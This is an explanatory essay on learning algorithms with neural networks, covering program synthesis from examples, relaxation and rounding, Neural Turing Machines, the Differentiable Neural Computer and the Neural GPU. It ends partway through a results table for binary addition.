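# Neural networks as a route to program synthesis: can algorithms be learned in continuous weights?

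## Programs learned from examples, and what it means to learn one without discrete state

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program from a statement of what it should do. In *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama (2018) distinguishes it from compiling because a synthesizer has to search for a way to do the task, whereas a compiler translates a description by fixed rules. The statement can be a logical formula, an English sentence or, most conveniently for people who do not program, a few example inputs with their correct outputs.

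For decades, building a program from examples meant searching through programs in some language until one fitted. Since 2014, researchers have also tried taking a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and adjusting the weights until the network itself carries out the algorithm. The result may contain no program that a person could read, and its computation may use real-valued quantities instead of definite conditions such as "carry the one". People disagree about how far to trust such a network on inputs unlike its training examples, partly because they use "discrete" to mean several different things.

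### A small task and a large search

Suppose a spreadsheet user wants to abbreviate a column of long names. She types two abbreviations by hand, "IBM" for "International Business Machines" and "POPL" for "Principles Of Programming Languages". This task comes from *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011), which describes a system that finds a program to fill in the rest. The program needed here is a loop that copies the *w*-th capital letter of the input on pass *w*, stops when there is no such letter, and joins the copies.

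Another program, which takes the first letter of every word, also fits both examples. On "International Conference on Software Engineering", the loop over capitals gives "ICSE", while the first-letter program gives "ICoSE". Such ambiguity is normal: in their survey *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) estimate that the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J." may be consistent with millions of programs, most of which overfit it. A synthesizer therefore needs a way to rank the candidates, and the user needs a chance to add another example when the top candidate is wrong. Gulwani's system typically took one to four such rounds, each under a tenth of a second.

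Early program synthesis started from a complete formal specification supplied by the user. A theorem prover proved that a suitable output always exists, and the program was extracted from the proof. Writing the specification was often as hard as writing the program, so people turned to examples. Summers's *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (1977) presented THESYS, a system that worked out the computation behind each example, then the conditions for choosing between those computations, and then a recurrence relation from which it built a recursive program. Biermann followed in 1978 with a method for a class of Lisp programs. Synthesis from examples reached a mass public much later, after a woman asked Gulwani whether Excel could merge a column of first names with a column of last names, as Microsoft Research's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* recounts. His 2011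 paper led to FlashFill, which shipped in Excel 2013 and which Solar-Lezama calls the first commercial application of program synthesis. Language models that write code from a description are now the best-known synthesizers, but search is still used alongside them, partly because it doesn't need a large body of training data.

The search is hard because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. If each line can be any of ten instructions, there are a hundred two-line programs and ten billion ten-line ones. Gulwani and colleagues write that a leading system of the time could search a space of 10^79 programs, whereas finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function for computing checksums, would mean searching a space of 10^5943.

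Pruning can shrink the search. The review article *Search-based Program Synthesis* describes an enumerator that tries expressions in order of size and discards any that behaves like an earlier one on the inputs seen so far. Suppose the goal is an expression larger than both *x* and *y*, and the only test input is *x* = 0, *y* = 1. The enumerator keeps *x* and *y*, drops the constants 0 and 1 because they equal *x* and *y* on this input, and soon reaches *y* + *y*, which passes. A checker then finds an input on which *y* + *y* fails, such as *x* = 1, *y* = 0, adds it to the tests, and the enumeration restarts. This pruning delays the explosion in the number of expressions but doesn't prevent it, and FlashFill is fast largely because Gulwani kept its language small.

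### Writing the program or acting like it

*Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) distinguishes program synthesis from program induction, a distinction central to most of the neural work. Both kinds of system take in examples and then answer queries. A synthesis system also outputs the program it is using, whereas an induction system is trained to behave like the program without ever writing it out, and nobody can see how it produces its answers.

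In Kant's illustration, Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), then asks for the answer at 10. Bob replies 100, and he also gets the answer at 24 right. Alice still can't be sure that Bob is squaring, rather than doing something that has only agreed with squaring so far. She can try very large numbers, negative numbers or π, and each success should raise her confidence, but no number of successes can make her certain. If Bob tells her that his rule is *x* squared, she can check the rule itself.

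In 2016 most neural systems that learned programs did not write them out. Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *TERPRET*, listed about ten networks with program-like parts and observed that none of them produced a program as output. The program was hidden in a controller, the learned component that decides at each step what to read, write and do next. Gaunt and colleagues preferred source code because people can inspect, debug and modify it, and because programming languages already make it easy to express the algorithms people want, which should favour solutions that hold up on data unlike the training data. They did not claim that source code is always better. For example, it isn't expected to help with classifying images.

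The field uses "induction" and "synthesis" loosely. Gaunt and colleagues subtitled their paper "A Probabilistic Programming Language for Program Induction", but their system returns readable source code, which is synthesis in Kant's sense.

Induction also takes more data. Gulwani and colleagues note that such networks typically need several thousand examples per task, while FlashFill needs only one or two. The advantage of induction is that it avoids searching a space of 10^79 candidates. Researchers later compared networks that write programs with networks that imitate a program's behavior, using the kind of task FlashFill handles.

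### Turning a choice into a mixture

That offer depends on gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. It starts with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, it calculates how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The method needs a loss that changes smoothly, which programs do not provide. If a line can hold either "add one" or "double", swapping the instructions makes the output jump, and there is no instruction halfway between them at which to calculate a slope.

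Relaxation lets a program line use a mixture of instructions instead of just one. Each instruction gets a score, a formula (usually the softmax) turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the line outputs the weighted average of the instructions' results. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for "add one" and 0.3 for "double", the input is 3 and the right answer is 6. "Add one" gives 4 and "double" gives 6, so the line outputs 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6, with a squared error of 1.96. The error now has a slope, because a little more weight on "double" brings the output closer to 6. One step of gradient descent on the two scores, with a step size of 0.5, moves the weights to about 0.42 and 0.58 and the output to about 5.16, which reduces the error to 0.70.

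Argmax turns the scores back into a single instruction by picking the option with the highest score. In the example above, it would have returned the wrong instruction, "add one", before the update and "double" after it. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) describes Neural Programmer, a network that chains built-in arithmetic and logic operations, as using soft selection in training and hard selection of this kind at test time.

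Mixtures cause problems when they accumulate. In *Neural Functional Programming* (2016), Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues built a small programming language in which each step averages over every possible instruction. For example, one instruction might store a 1 in the next free memory cell with probability 0.5 and otherwise do nothing, and the next might do the same with a 2. The marker for the next free cell then points at cell 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the first cell holds a mixture of 0, 1 and 2. The mixing gets worse in longer programs, and Feser and colleagues found that it substantially hurt learning. To address this, they set aside one fresh cell at every step, whatever the instruction, so that uncertainty about one step could not blur the results of another.

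Rounding itself can also reduce accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from networks of logic gates, in which each unit chooses one of the 16 possible functions of two bits. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing the trained mixtures with their top gates can lower accuracy by 3% on the same images. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example of how this happens. A unit puts weight 0.4 on "copy A", 0.3 on "copy B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to "A or B", but argmax picks "copy A" because it has the largest weight.

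Making the weights more lopsided need not remove this problem. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proved that a network can be optimal among relaxed networks, with every gate's weights as concentrated as one likes, and still round to a discrete network that is worse than the best discrete network by a fixed amount. In his construction, the leftover weight per gate shrinks towards zero while the number of gates grows without limit.

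The effect of rounding varies from case to case. Yousefi and colleagues closed 98% of the gap between the trained network and its rounded version by making the network choose single gates, with some random noise, during training and using the mixture of gates only to compute gradients. But they worked with image classifiers, which lose only some accuracy when a few gates are wrong, whereas one wrong gate makes an adder give wrong sums. Feser and colleagues, working with much smaller programs, had almost no gap, as nearly every run that reached zero training error also gave a correct program after rounding.

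### Where the discreteness sits

A computation can be discrete in its program, in its running state and in the symbols it reads out, and these come apart.

The program is discrete if it consists of definite instructions, as in FlashFill, and continuous if it consists of real-valued weights or a mixture of instructions. The running state, the machine's condition at one step, is discrete if it takes one of a finite list of values and continuous if it is a vector of real numbers that can lie between such values. The readout is discrete if the machine outputs a definite symbol at each step, such as 0 or 1, rather than an intermediate value like 0.6.

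"Learning an algorithm without discrete state" can therefore mean that no written program exists, that the state is a real vector while the algorithm runs, or both. A network with real weights that rounds its memory to one of a few values after every step has no written program but does have discrete state. In Feser and colleagues' language, the program and the state are both continuous during training and become discrete once the parameters are rounded. The controllers in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) keep real weights and a real-valued state while they run.

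The readout nearly always stays discrete. Papazov and colleagues' controllers take an argmax over the possible symbols at every step and write the result into a grid outside the network. This is partly because the answer to a sum has to consist of digits. It also keeps small errors in the state out of the external memory, since a slightly inaccurate state still writes an exact 1. The errors can remain in the state, though, and addition shows what happens when they do.

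### Adding with two states

Schoolbook binary addition works from right to left and requires remembering only whether there is a carry. Engineers describe this as a finite-state transducer, which *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) defines by a finite set of states, an input alphabet, an output alphabet, a start state, and two rules that give the next state and the output from the current state and input. For addition, the states are "no carry" and "carry", and each input is a pair of bits. Ladner and Fischer give the rules in *Parallel Prefix Computation*. The next state is "carry" if both bits are 1, or if exactly one is 1 and there was already a carry. The output bit is 1 if the two input bits and the incoming carry contain an odd number of 1s.

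Here is 0111 + 0001, or 7 + 1:

| Step | State before | Bits read | Bit written | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no carry | 1, 1 | 0 | carry |
| 2 | carry | 1, 0 | 0 | carry |
| 3 | carry | 1, 0 | 0 | carry |
| 4 | carry | 0, 0 | 1 | no carry |

The written bits, read from the last step to the first, are 1000, which is 8. The leading zeros matter because the machine outputs only as many bits as it reads, so without them a carry left over at the end would be lost (Plaxton, 2005, *Finite State Machines*, lecture slides). Two states and four possible bit pairs give eight rules, which can add numbers of any length if the inputs have room for the final carry.

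The same machine can run on real numbers. Two weights replace the state, one on "no carry" and one on "carry", starting at 1 and 0. The pair 0, 0 moves all the weight to "no carry", the pair 1, 1 moves it all to "carry", and a mixed pair leaves the weights alone. The weights also score the two possible output bits, and argmax picks one. As long as one weight is exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, this is the carry machine in another notation. Papazov and colleagues prove more generally that their kind of controller can exactly reproduce any machine of this sort with *d* states using a state of *d* numbers. So a continuous state doesn't prevent a model from representing an algorithm exactly.

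Learning it exactly is harder, because gradient descent need not stop at exactly 0 and 1. Suppose training leaves a small leak, so that each mixed pair shifts 1% of the "carry" weight to "no carry". After ten mixed pairs the "carry" weight is 0.90, and argmax still gives the right bit. After 68 it is 0.505, and after 69 it is 0.4998, which makes the next bit wrong. This machine correctly adds every pair of numbers up to 70 digits long but fails on some longer ones, so it has not learned addition exactly.

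### Tests and training signals

This is why researchers are interested in length generalisation, which means being right on inputs longer than any seen in training. Length is convenient to vary because the intended algorithm does not depend on it. Zaremba (2016), in *Learning Algorithms from Data*, used multi-digit addition for a similar purpose. He defined an algorithm as any function that a short program can express, and judged success on inputs outside the range of the training distribution, since a network could get the inputs inside it right by memorising.

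The usual score is exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. This is much harsher than scoring digit by digit. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, gets a whole 100-digit answer right about 37% of the time. Papers also use different thresholds for counting a length as reached, so the lengths they report are hard to compare. Papazov and colleagues note that earlier work required above 95% exact match, whereas they require every action at every step to be correct.

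The choice of test inputs matters at least as much. In two random binary numbers, each position is a mixed pair half the time, so long runs of mixed pairs are extremely rare. The leaky adder would fail on fewer than one in 10^17 random 5,000-digit sums. For this sort of reason, Papazov and colleagues report two figures: the length a controller reaches on random pairs, and the length it reaches on a stricter test that also includes numbers made of a single repeated digit. Even the stricter test would miss the leaky adder's error, because in binary no two repeated-digit numbers send a carry along a row of mixed pairs, whereas adding 1 to a long string of 1s does. Exact learning requires a procedure that is right on every valid input, which no finite test can establish.

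Learners also differ in what they see during training. An input-output pair for the sum above contains only 0111, 0001 and 1000. An execution trace also records the steps, like the rows of the table. Gulwani and colleagues note that traces give the synthesizer more information but are more work for people to provide. A trace can include the whole table, or it can omit the two state columns and keep only what the machine read and wrote, so that the learner has to work out for itself that there is a carry. Papazov and colleagues train on the reduced kind, partly because Gold proved in 1967 that input-output pairs alone cannot identify every computable function. They took their traces from expert controllers they had designed by hand, so a correct discrete program existed for each task before training began.

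## Copying and sorting with a soft memory: the Neural Turing Machine, 2014

A finite-state machine like the carry machine cannot copy a list of arbitrary length. To repeat a list after it has ended, the machine needs a separate state for every possible list, which means 2^160 states for lists of just 20 eight-bit vectors. Computer programs avoid this by keeping data in a memory separate from the instructions. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a neural network a separate memory too, in a form that gradient descent can train from input-output pairs, without execution traces. The name refers to Alan Turing's model of a computer, a finite-state device that reads and writes on an endless tape. The paper is also one of a series of replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 objection that neural networks cannot assign values to variables or handle structures of varying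 length.

### A controller and a table of numbers

The memory is a table of real numbers. In the 2014 experiments it had 128 rows, or cells, of 20 numbers each. At each time step the controller, an ordinary neural network, takes in the current input and whatever the machine read from memory one step earlier. It outputs a prediction and a set of numbers that control one or more heads, which read from and write to the memory. Some versions used an LSTM as the controller, a standard recurrent network that carries a vector from step to step. Others used a feedforward network, which keeps nothing between steps, so anything needed later had to be stored in the memory. The feedforward version used for copying had 17,162 trainable weights, and adding rows to the memory would not have increased that number.

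A head in a conventional computer visits one cell at a time. Graves and colleagues instead let each head spread its attention over all the cells at once. Each cell *i* gets a share *w*(*i*), which is never negative, and the shares sum to one. They call these shares a weighting, but "focus" is a safer word here because the shares change at every step, while the network's own weights stay fixed after training.

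Reading returns the average of the cells, weighted by the focus:

`r = Σ w(i) M(i)`

Here *M*(*i*) is the row of numbers in cell *i*. If a head has 0.9 of its focus on a cell holding (1, 0) and 0.1 on a cell holding (0, 1), it reads (0.9, 0.1).

Writing has two parts, an erasure and then an addition:

`M(i) ← M(i) × [1 − w(i) e]`

`M(i) ← M(i) + w(i) a`

The controller supplies the erase vector *e*, with entries between 0 and 1, and the add vector *a*, which holds the new content. If the focus is entirely on one cell and every entry of *e* is close to 1, *a* replaces nearly all of the old content. With a focus of 0.97, replacing a 1 with a 0 leaves about 0.03. Since *e* and *a* have a separate entry for each of the 20 columns, a head can also change part of a cell and leave the rest alone.

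### Where the head goes next

The machine computes a new focus at each step in four operations. It begins with a search by content. The controller puts out a key *k*, a vector of the same length as a cell, and a key strength *β*. The machine compares the key with every cell and turns the similarities into shares with a softmax:

`c(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σ exp(β K[k, M(j)])`

*K* is the cosine similarity, the dot product *u*·*v* divided by the lengths of *u* and *v*, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If three cells hold (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the key is (1, 0), the similarities are 1, 0 and 0.71. The matching cell gets 0.47 of the focus with *β* = 1 and 0.95 with *β* = 10.

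Next, a gate *g* between 0 and 1 blends this result with *p*, the head's focus at the previous step:

`b(i) = g c(i) + (1 − g) p(i)`

The head moves to wherever the key matches when *g* = 1, and stays where it was regardless of the key when *g* = 0.

The third operation moves the focus along the memory. The controller puts out a set of shift weights *s*, for example one each for moving back a cell, staying and moving forward, and the machine applies them to every cell's share:

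`h(i) = Σ b(j) s(i − j)`

Positions wrap around, so a head that moves forward from the last cell arrives at the first. Together, the gate and the shift let a head find a cell by its content, find a cell and then step to its neighbour, or move through memory one cell at a time regardless of content, as a program does when it loops over an array. The fourth operation, sharpening, counteracts the way the shift can blur a head's focus across neighbouring cells.

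### Blur, and the repair

Suppose a head should stay on its cell, but the controller's shift weights are 0.1 for moving back, 0.8 for staying and 0.1 for moving forward. After one step, the original cell has 0.80 of the focus. After two, it has 0.66, which is 0.8 × 0.8 plus the 0.1 × 0.1 that returns from each neighbour. After 20, it has about 0.20, and the head reads a blend of several cells.

Sharpening raises every share to a power *γ* of at least 1 and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

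`w(i) = h(i)^γ / Σ h(j)^γ`

With *γ* = 2, the shares 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the middle share to 0.64 / 0.66, or about 0.97. If the machine does this after every shift, the focus on the right cell settles at about 0.96, no matter how many steps follow. The leaky adder in the previous section had no such correction, so its error grew until an answer flipped.

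A head's position is part of the machine's running state, and although it is continuous, it has to behave like a single discrete address. Sharpening pushes it towards one address without rounding, and the result approaches an argmax as *γ* grows. But sharpening favours whichever cell has the largest weight, so if accumulated error makes that the wrong cell, sharpening reinforces the mistake. If two cells have exactly equal weights, no value of *γ* can separate them.

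### Copying

Graves and colleagues trained their networks to copy sequences of random eight-bit vectors. The network received a sequence followed by an end marker, then had to reproduce the sequence with no further input. The training sequences were 1 to 20 vectors long. An LSTM without external memory learned the task much more slowly and ended with a higher error.

On sequences longer than 20 vectors, the LSTM's copies got worse quickly, and the stretch it copied correctly at the beginning got shorter as the sequence got longer. The Neural Turing Machine copied example sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120 it got a few more bits wrong and made one serious error, producing one vector twice, so that every later vector came out one place late. A head that failed to advance once would have this effect. The memory limited copying to 128 vectors, because a head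 that moves past the last cell wraps around and overwrites the first.

To find out how the network copied, Graves and colleagues plotted the focus of the heads and the vectors passing through them. The focus was sharp, it moved one cell per step, and the read head visited the same cells in the same order as the write head had. They summarised the procedure as a short program, which in slightly different words is:

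```
go to the start cell
until the end marker arrives:
    store the next input vector in the current cell
    move forward one cell
go back to the start cell
repeat:
    output the contents of the current cell
    move forward one cell
```

The network uses content addressing to jump back to the start and shifts to move from one memory location to the next. Graves and colleagues add that copying would not extend to long sequences without shifts relative to the previous position, and that the focus would probably lose precision without sharpening.

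The program is a good but inexact description of what the network does. It would copy 120 vectors perfectly in a memory of 128 cells, but the network didn't. The researchers inferred the program by eye from plots like these, and that method would not reveal a small leak in the head's movement.

Later work suggests that the slip at 120 came more from that particular training run than from the design. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines*, trained the original architecture on lengths up to 20 and tested it on 10,000 random sequences at each of several lengths. The test sequences all had exactly half their bits set to 1, and the training sequences never did, so the two sets could not overlap. The network made no errors at lengths 10, 20 and 30. At length 50, 13 sequences contained a wrong bit. At length 120, six times the longest training length, 36 did, which is an exact-match accuracy of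 99.64%. No sequence had more than one wrong bit, and none slipped out of place.

### Counting the repetitions

The repeat copy task requires a stopping condition, which the copying program lacks. The network receives a sequence and a number, and must output the sequence that many times, followed by an end marker. Graves and colleagues trained on sequences of up to ten vectors with up to ten repetitions. They supplied the number as a single real value, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data.

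The network learned to run the copying loop repeatedly, apparently using one extra memory cell to point back to the start of the sequence. It copied sequences of 20 vectors almost perfectly. With 20 repetitions, it still copied the sequence fairly accurately but lost count, and after the eleventh repetition it emitted the end marker after every pass. Graves and colleagues attributed this to the count being represented as a number, which does not easily generalize beyond a fixed range. The network moves through memory by repeating the same small step, so it can continue past the sequence lengths used in training. To stop after 20 passes, it must compare a tally with an input value larger than any in training, and the training data does not determine how it should respond to such a value.

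Aleš repeated this task too, with mixed results. On sequences of 20 vectors repeated 20 times, 104 of 10,000 outputs contained an error. On sequences of 10 vectors repeated 20 times, 4,418 did, and 19 of them had more than 100 wrong bits. If errors had just accumulated with each step, the longer task would have had worse results, so there must be another cause.

Content addressing mattered more in a task called associative recall. The network received a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then one of those items again, and had to output the item that followed it in the list. After each item in the list, the network stored a compressed summary of it. When the repeated item arrived, the network computed the same summary, searched the memory for it and shifted one cell forward, to where the next item began. Graves and colleagues trained on lists of two to six items, and the version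 with a feedforward controller was nearly perfect on lists of twelve.

### Sorting by position

For the sorting task, each input was a list of 20 random binary vectors, each with a priority drawn uniformly from the range −1 to 1. The network had to output the 16 vectors with the highest priorities, in order. Graves and colleagues wanted to see whether the network would find heap sort, a standard method that keeps items in a branching tree and repeatedly compares them, so they chose 16 items to suit a tree of depth four.

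The network instead wrote each vector to a cell that a linear function of the vector's priority closely predicted, and the read head then went through the cells in order. A person could sort exam papers this way, without comparing any two of them, by laying each one along a long table at a distance proportional to its mark and then picking them up from one end.

Sorting by position works, but unlike comparison sorting, it requires a priority range known in advance, priorities that are spread out, and plenty of memory. If 20 random priorities fall into 128 equal intervals, one per cell, at least two vectors share a cell in about four lists out of five. With 50 vectors, a collision is practically certain. Vectors written to the same cell blur together and lose their order, so the network must have done more than follow the linear rule, unless it often made mistakes. The best feedforward version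 used eight read and eight write heads and about 508,000 weights, 30 times as many as for copying, so it could have learned corrections that a straight-line fit would miss. Graves and colleagues showed that the network learned the task much better than an LSTM, but did not report how many lists it sorted without error.

They also reported no sorting results for lists longer than 20, so sorting has no counterpart to the copying test at length 120. According to *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015), which trained a different network on the steps of a sorting algorithm, neither LSTMs nor Neural Turing Machines had by then been shown to sort arrays much longer than those in their training data. The closest later test of this used the Neural Turing Machine's successor.

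### The Differentiable Neural Computer

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, listed three faults in the 2014 design. Nothing prevented two blocks of data from overlapping in memory. The machine could not free a cell for reuse. And when the write head jumped to a new area, the machine could not recover the order of its writes before and after the jump. Their Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) kept the controller, the soft reads and the erase-then-add writes, but replaced the shift with records of which cells were in use and the order in which they were written.

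The differentiable neural computer (DNC) stores a usage value between 0 and 1 for every memory cell. Writing to a cell raises its usage, and after reading a cell the controller can lower its usage through a "free gate". To find room for new data, the DNC sorts the cells from least to most used. Each cell's share of the write focus is its free fraction (1 minus its usage) times the usage of every cell before it in the order. With usages of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the shares are 0.8, 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and 0. If every cell is full, all the shares are 0 and the DNC has no free cell to write to. Sorting is a discrete operation, so the shares jump whenever two cells swap places. Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when they computed gradients and found no harm to learning.

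To record the order of writes, the DNC keeps a table of links *L*, in which *L*(*i*, *j*) is close to 1 if the machine wrote to cell *i* straight after cell *j*. Multiplying the current read focus by this table moves the focus to whatever the machine wrote next, wherever that is in memory. In one demonstration, a DNC with ten cells copied ten short sequences in turn, 50 vectors in all, by freeing each cell as soon as it was read. In another, Graves and colleagues trained 20 networks per setting on copying sequences of up to 100 vectors. The error fell in abrupt drops, which they interpreted as the moments when a network found a copying procedure that works at greater lengths. Networks without the link table could not easily learn the task.

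In *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) also trained DNCs on random graphs and tested them on a map of the London Underground. An example question is where a traveller ends up after starting at Bond Street and going one stop on the Central line, four on the Circle line and two on the Jubilee line. The DNC got 98.8% of such seven-step journeys right. It got only 55.3% of four-step shortest paths right, so any search it had learned fell well short of a correct shortest-path algorithm. An LSTM averaged 37% on the first and easiest stage of training for the journey task. The DNC needed this kind of staged training, from easy to hard, for nearly every task.

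The link table in the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) reintroduced blur, because following a link passes on most of the focus but not all of it. If each link carries 97% of the focus to the right cell, less than half is left after 23 reads, and about 5% after 100. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) identified this exponential loss and added a sharpening step similar to the one in the 2014 machine. It also made the machine erase the contents of freed cells. The original DNC only lowered a freed cell's usage, so a later search by content could still find the old data. With these changes and a better content search, the DNC solved a large repeated-copy task that the original could not. Sharpening helped on some tasks and not on others.

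Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Memory Machines*, trained several networks to output the four lowest-priority items, in order, from lists of 4 to 16 items, then tested them on lists of up to 50. At 50 items, the differentiable neural computer (DNC) had an accuracy of 55.8%, close to chance, while their own new architecture reached 72.1%. The DNC had only 26 memory cells, so it could not have kept all 50 items. It would have had to discard items that were no longer among the lowest four. That procedure works for a list of any length, but training evidently did not produce it. The result is weaker evidence about the 2014 machine because the DNC has no shift operation for placing items by position.

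### Getting it to train again

Graves and colleagues did not publish code with the 2014 paper, and other people found the machine hard to rebuild. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, looked at seven open-source versions. In several, the gradients sometimes became "not a number" during training, which ended the run. Others learned slowly or gave no figures for speed. Collier and Beel suspected that the cause was the initial contents of the memory, which the original paper had not specified. Five of the seven versions filled the memory with random numbers. When Collier and Beel did the same, their networks failed to learn copying in the time allowed. Networks that started with the same tiny constant, 10^-6, in every cell learned it about 3.5 times faster than networks whose starting contents were set by training. Their networks learned to copy four to five times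 faster than an LSTM. They trained and tested on the same lengths, up to 20, so their results show that the machine can learn copying reliably, but not whether it can copy longer sequences than it was trained on.

Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, traced the broken runs to the sharpening formula. When the focus is spread evenly over 128 cells, each share is 1/128. Raising it to the power 22 gives 2^-154, which is smaller than any positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so every share becomes zero and the formula divides zero by zero. They did the calculation with logarithms instead, which gives the same answer without the tiny numbers.

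They then trained the repaired machine on six tasks, including writing out a string twice, addition and reversing a string. Training lengths went up to 40 and test lengths from 41 to 120, with a larger memory for the longer inputs. On every task, the best of ten runs got every random test input right, whereas the best LSTM never exceeded 14%. Average accuracy across all runs was 97%, but only 35% of the runs were perfect. Finding a machine that copies correctly at length 120 therefore requires training several and testing them on long inputs. These runs also had an advantage over the 2014 ones, because the controller received the exact symbol it had just output as its next input, whereas Graves and colleagues had given it nothing.

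Faria and Candido Junior also built a simpler version, with no content addressing, no sharpening and no controller state carried between steps. Instead of sharpening, it uses partial rounding at test time. The machine sets any shift weight below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest, so a head that has learned to move forward almost every time moves forward exactly. In this version 55% of the runs were perfect, but the failures were worse and the average accuracy was lower, at 93%.

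The simpler version also ran 3.6 to 18.5 times faster than the original, because it can process all the positions of a sequence at once. In the 2014 machine, each step depends on what the heads read at the previous step, so a long input requires many sequential steps, both in use and in training. The Neural GPU of 2015 was an early response to this slowness.

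## Binary addition and multiplication with the Neural GPU, 2015 to 2017

A Neural Turing Machine takes a number of steps proportional to the length of its input, and its controller does a fixed amount of calculation at each step. That is enough for copying, but schoolbook multiplication needs more because every digit of one number has to multiply every digit of the other. Two 20-bit numbers need 400 of these products, and two 2,000-bit numbers need 4 million. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) described a network that updates every position of its input at once at each step, so its total work grows with the square of the length. The network is called the Neural GPU, after the graphics chips that do many calculations in parallel.

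### A grid and a local rule

The network's whole state is a grid of cells, four columns wide and as long as the input, with 24 real numbers in each cell. Kaiser and Sutskever wrote numbers with the lowest digit first, so 5 + 14 is the nine-symbol string 1010+0111, and the answer, 19, is 11001. At the start, the network looks up a vector for each symbol and writes them down the first column. It sets the other three columns to zero and receives no further input.

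The network then updates the grid *n* times, where *n* is the number of symbols. Each update is a convolution, which computes a cell's new contents from the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, using the same weights everywhere in the grid. Two gates control how much changes:

`s ← u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)`

`u = σ(U′ ∗ s + B′)`

`r = σ(U″ ∗ s + B″)`

Here *s* is the grid, ∗ is convolution and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range −1 to 1. A cell keeps its old value where the update gate *u* is 1 and takes the new one where *u* is 0. The reset gate *r* controls how much of the old grid goes into the new value. *U*, *U*′ and *U*″ hold 3 × 3 × 24 × 24 = 5,184 weights each. The network applies two such units in turn at every update, and together they have about 31,000 weights, however long the input is.

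After the last update, the network turns each vector in the first column into a score for every possible symbol, and an argmax selects the highest-scoring one. Everything before that readout is continuous.

The two numbers in a sum are written one after the other, so bits with the same place value are far apart. The two-state carry machine would be enough if these bits arrived in pairs, but here the network also has to bring them together. A 3 × 3 convolution can move information by one place, so two convolutions per update, over *n* updates, can move a bit across the whole grid and back.

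### How local steps can multiply

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a finite number of states. All the cells update at once by the same rule, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Kaiser and Sutskever used cellular automata to explain why their network, the Neural GPU, should be able to multiply. The network works much like a cellular automaton, except that it has real-valued states and gates, and cellular automata can multiply two *n*-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to *n*. Atrubin (1965), in *A One-Dimensional Real-Time Iterative Multiplier*, gave a design for such a machine, which takes in both numbers one digit at a time, lowest first, and outputs the digits of the product.

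*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) gives the version that is easiest to follow, which uses a two-dimensional grid. The cell in row *i* and column *j* starts with the product of bit *i* of one number and bit *j* of the other, which counts towards the digit in place *i* + *j*. At each step, every value outside column 0 moves one row down and one column left, so all the products for the same place end up in the same cell of column 0. Meanwhile, the cells in column 0 pass carries down, so a cell holding 2 keeps 0 and sends 1 to the cell below.

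For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the table starts with a 1 in each cell of its first two rows and has two empty rows below for the carries. At each step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its neighbours. Column 0 starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. After one step, it has received the products from column 1 and holds 1, 2, 1, 0. After the second step it holds 1, 0, 2, 0, and after the third 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 with the lowest digit first.

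The Neural GPU can't use this scheme directly, because its grid is four columns wide, too narrow for a table of *n* × *n* products. It has to use time in place of the second dimension, as Atrubin's machine does. For example, the digits of the two numbers can slide past each other so that each pair meets in some cell at some step, and that cell adds their product to a running total. A grid of length *n* updated *n* times has about *n*² chances to do this.

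Wei trained a network of 321 weights on the table version, using numbers of two to six bits, and it got all 50 random products right at every length tested from 32 to 4,096 bits. But the task was much easier than the Neural GPU's. Wei laid out the products in advance, trained the network on the correct next grid for each intermediate grid, and rounded every cell to a whole number after each step when running the trained network. Kaiser and Sutskever gave their network only the two numbers and the answer.

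### The scores, and how many networks earned them

Kaiser and Sutskever trained on numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples of each length. They compared the Neural GPU with an LSTM with attention, a mechanism for looking back at any part of the input, and with a recurrent network with a trainable stack. The LSTM had about 200,000 weights. They tried the stack network only on addition. The scores are exact-match accuracy.

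| Task | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
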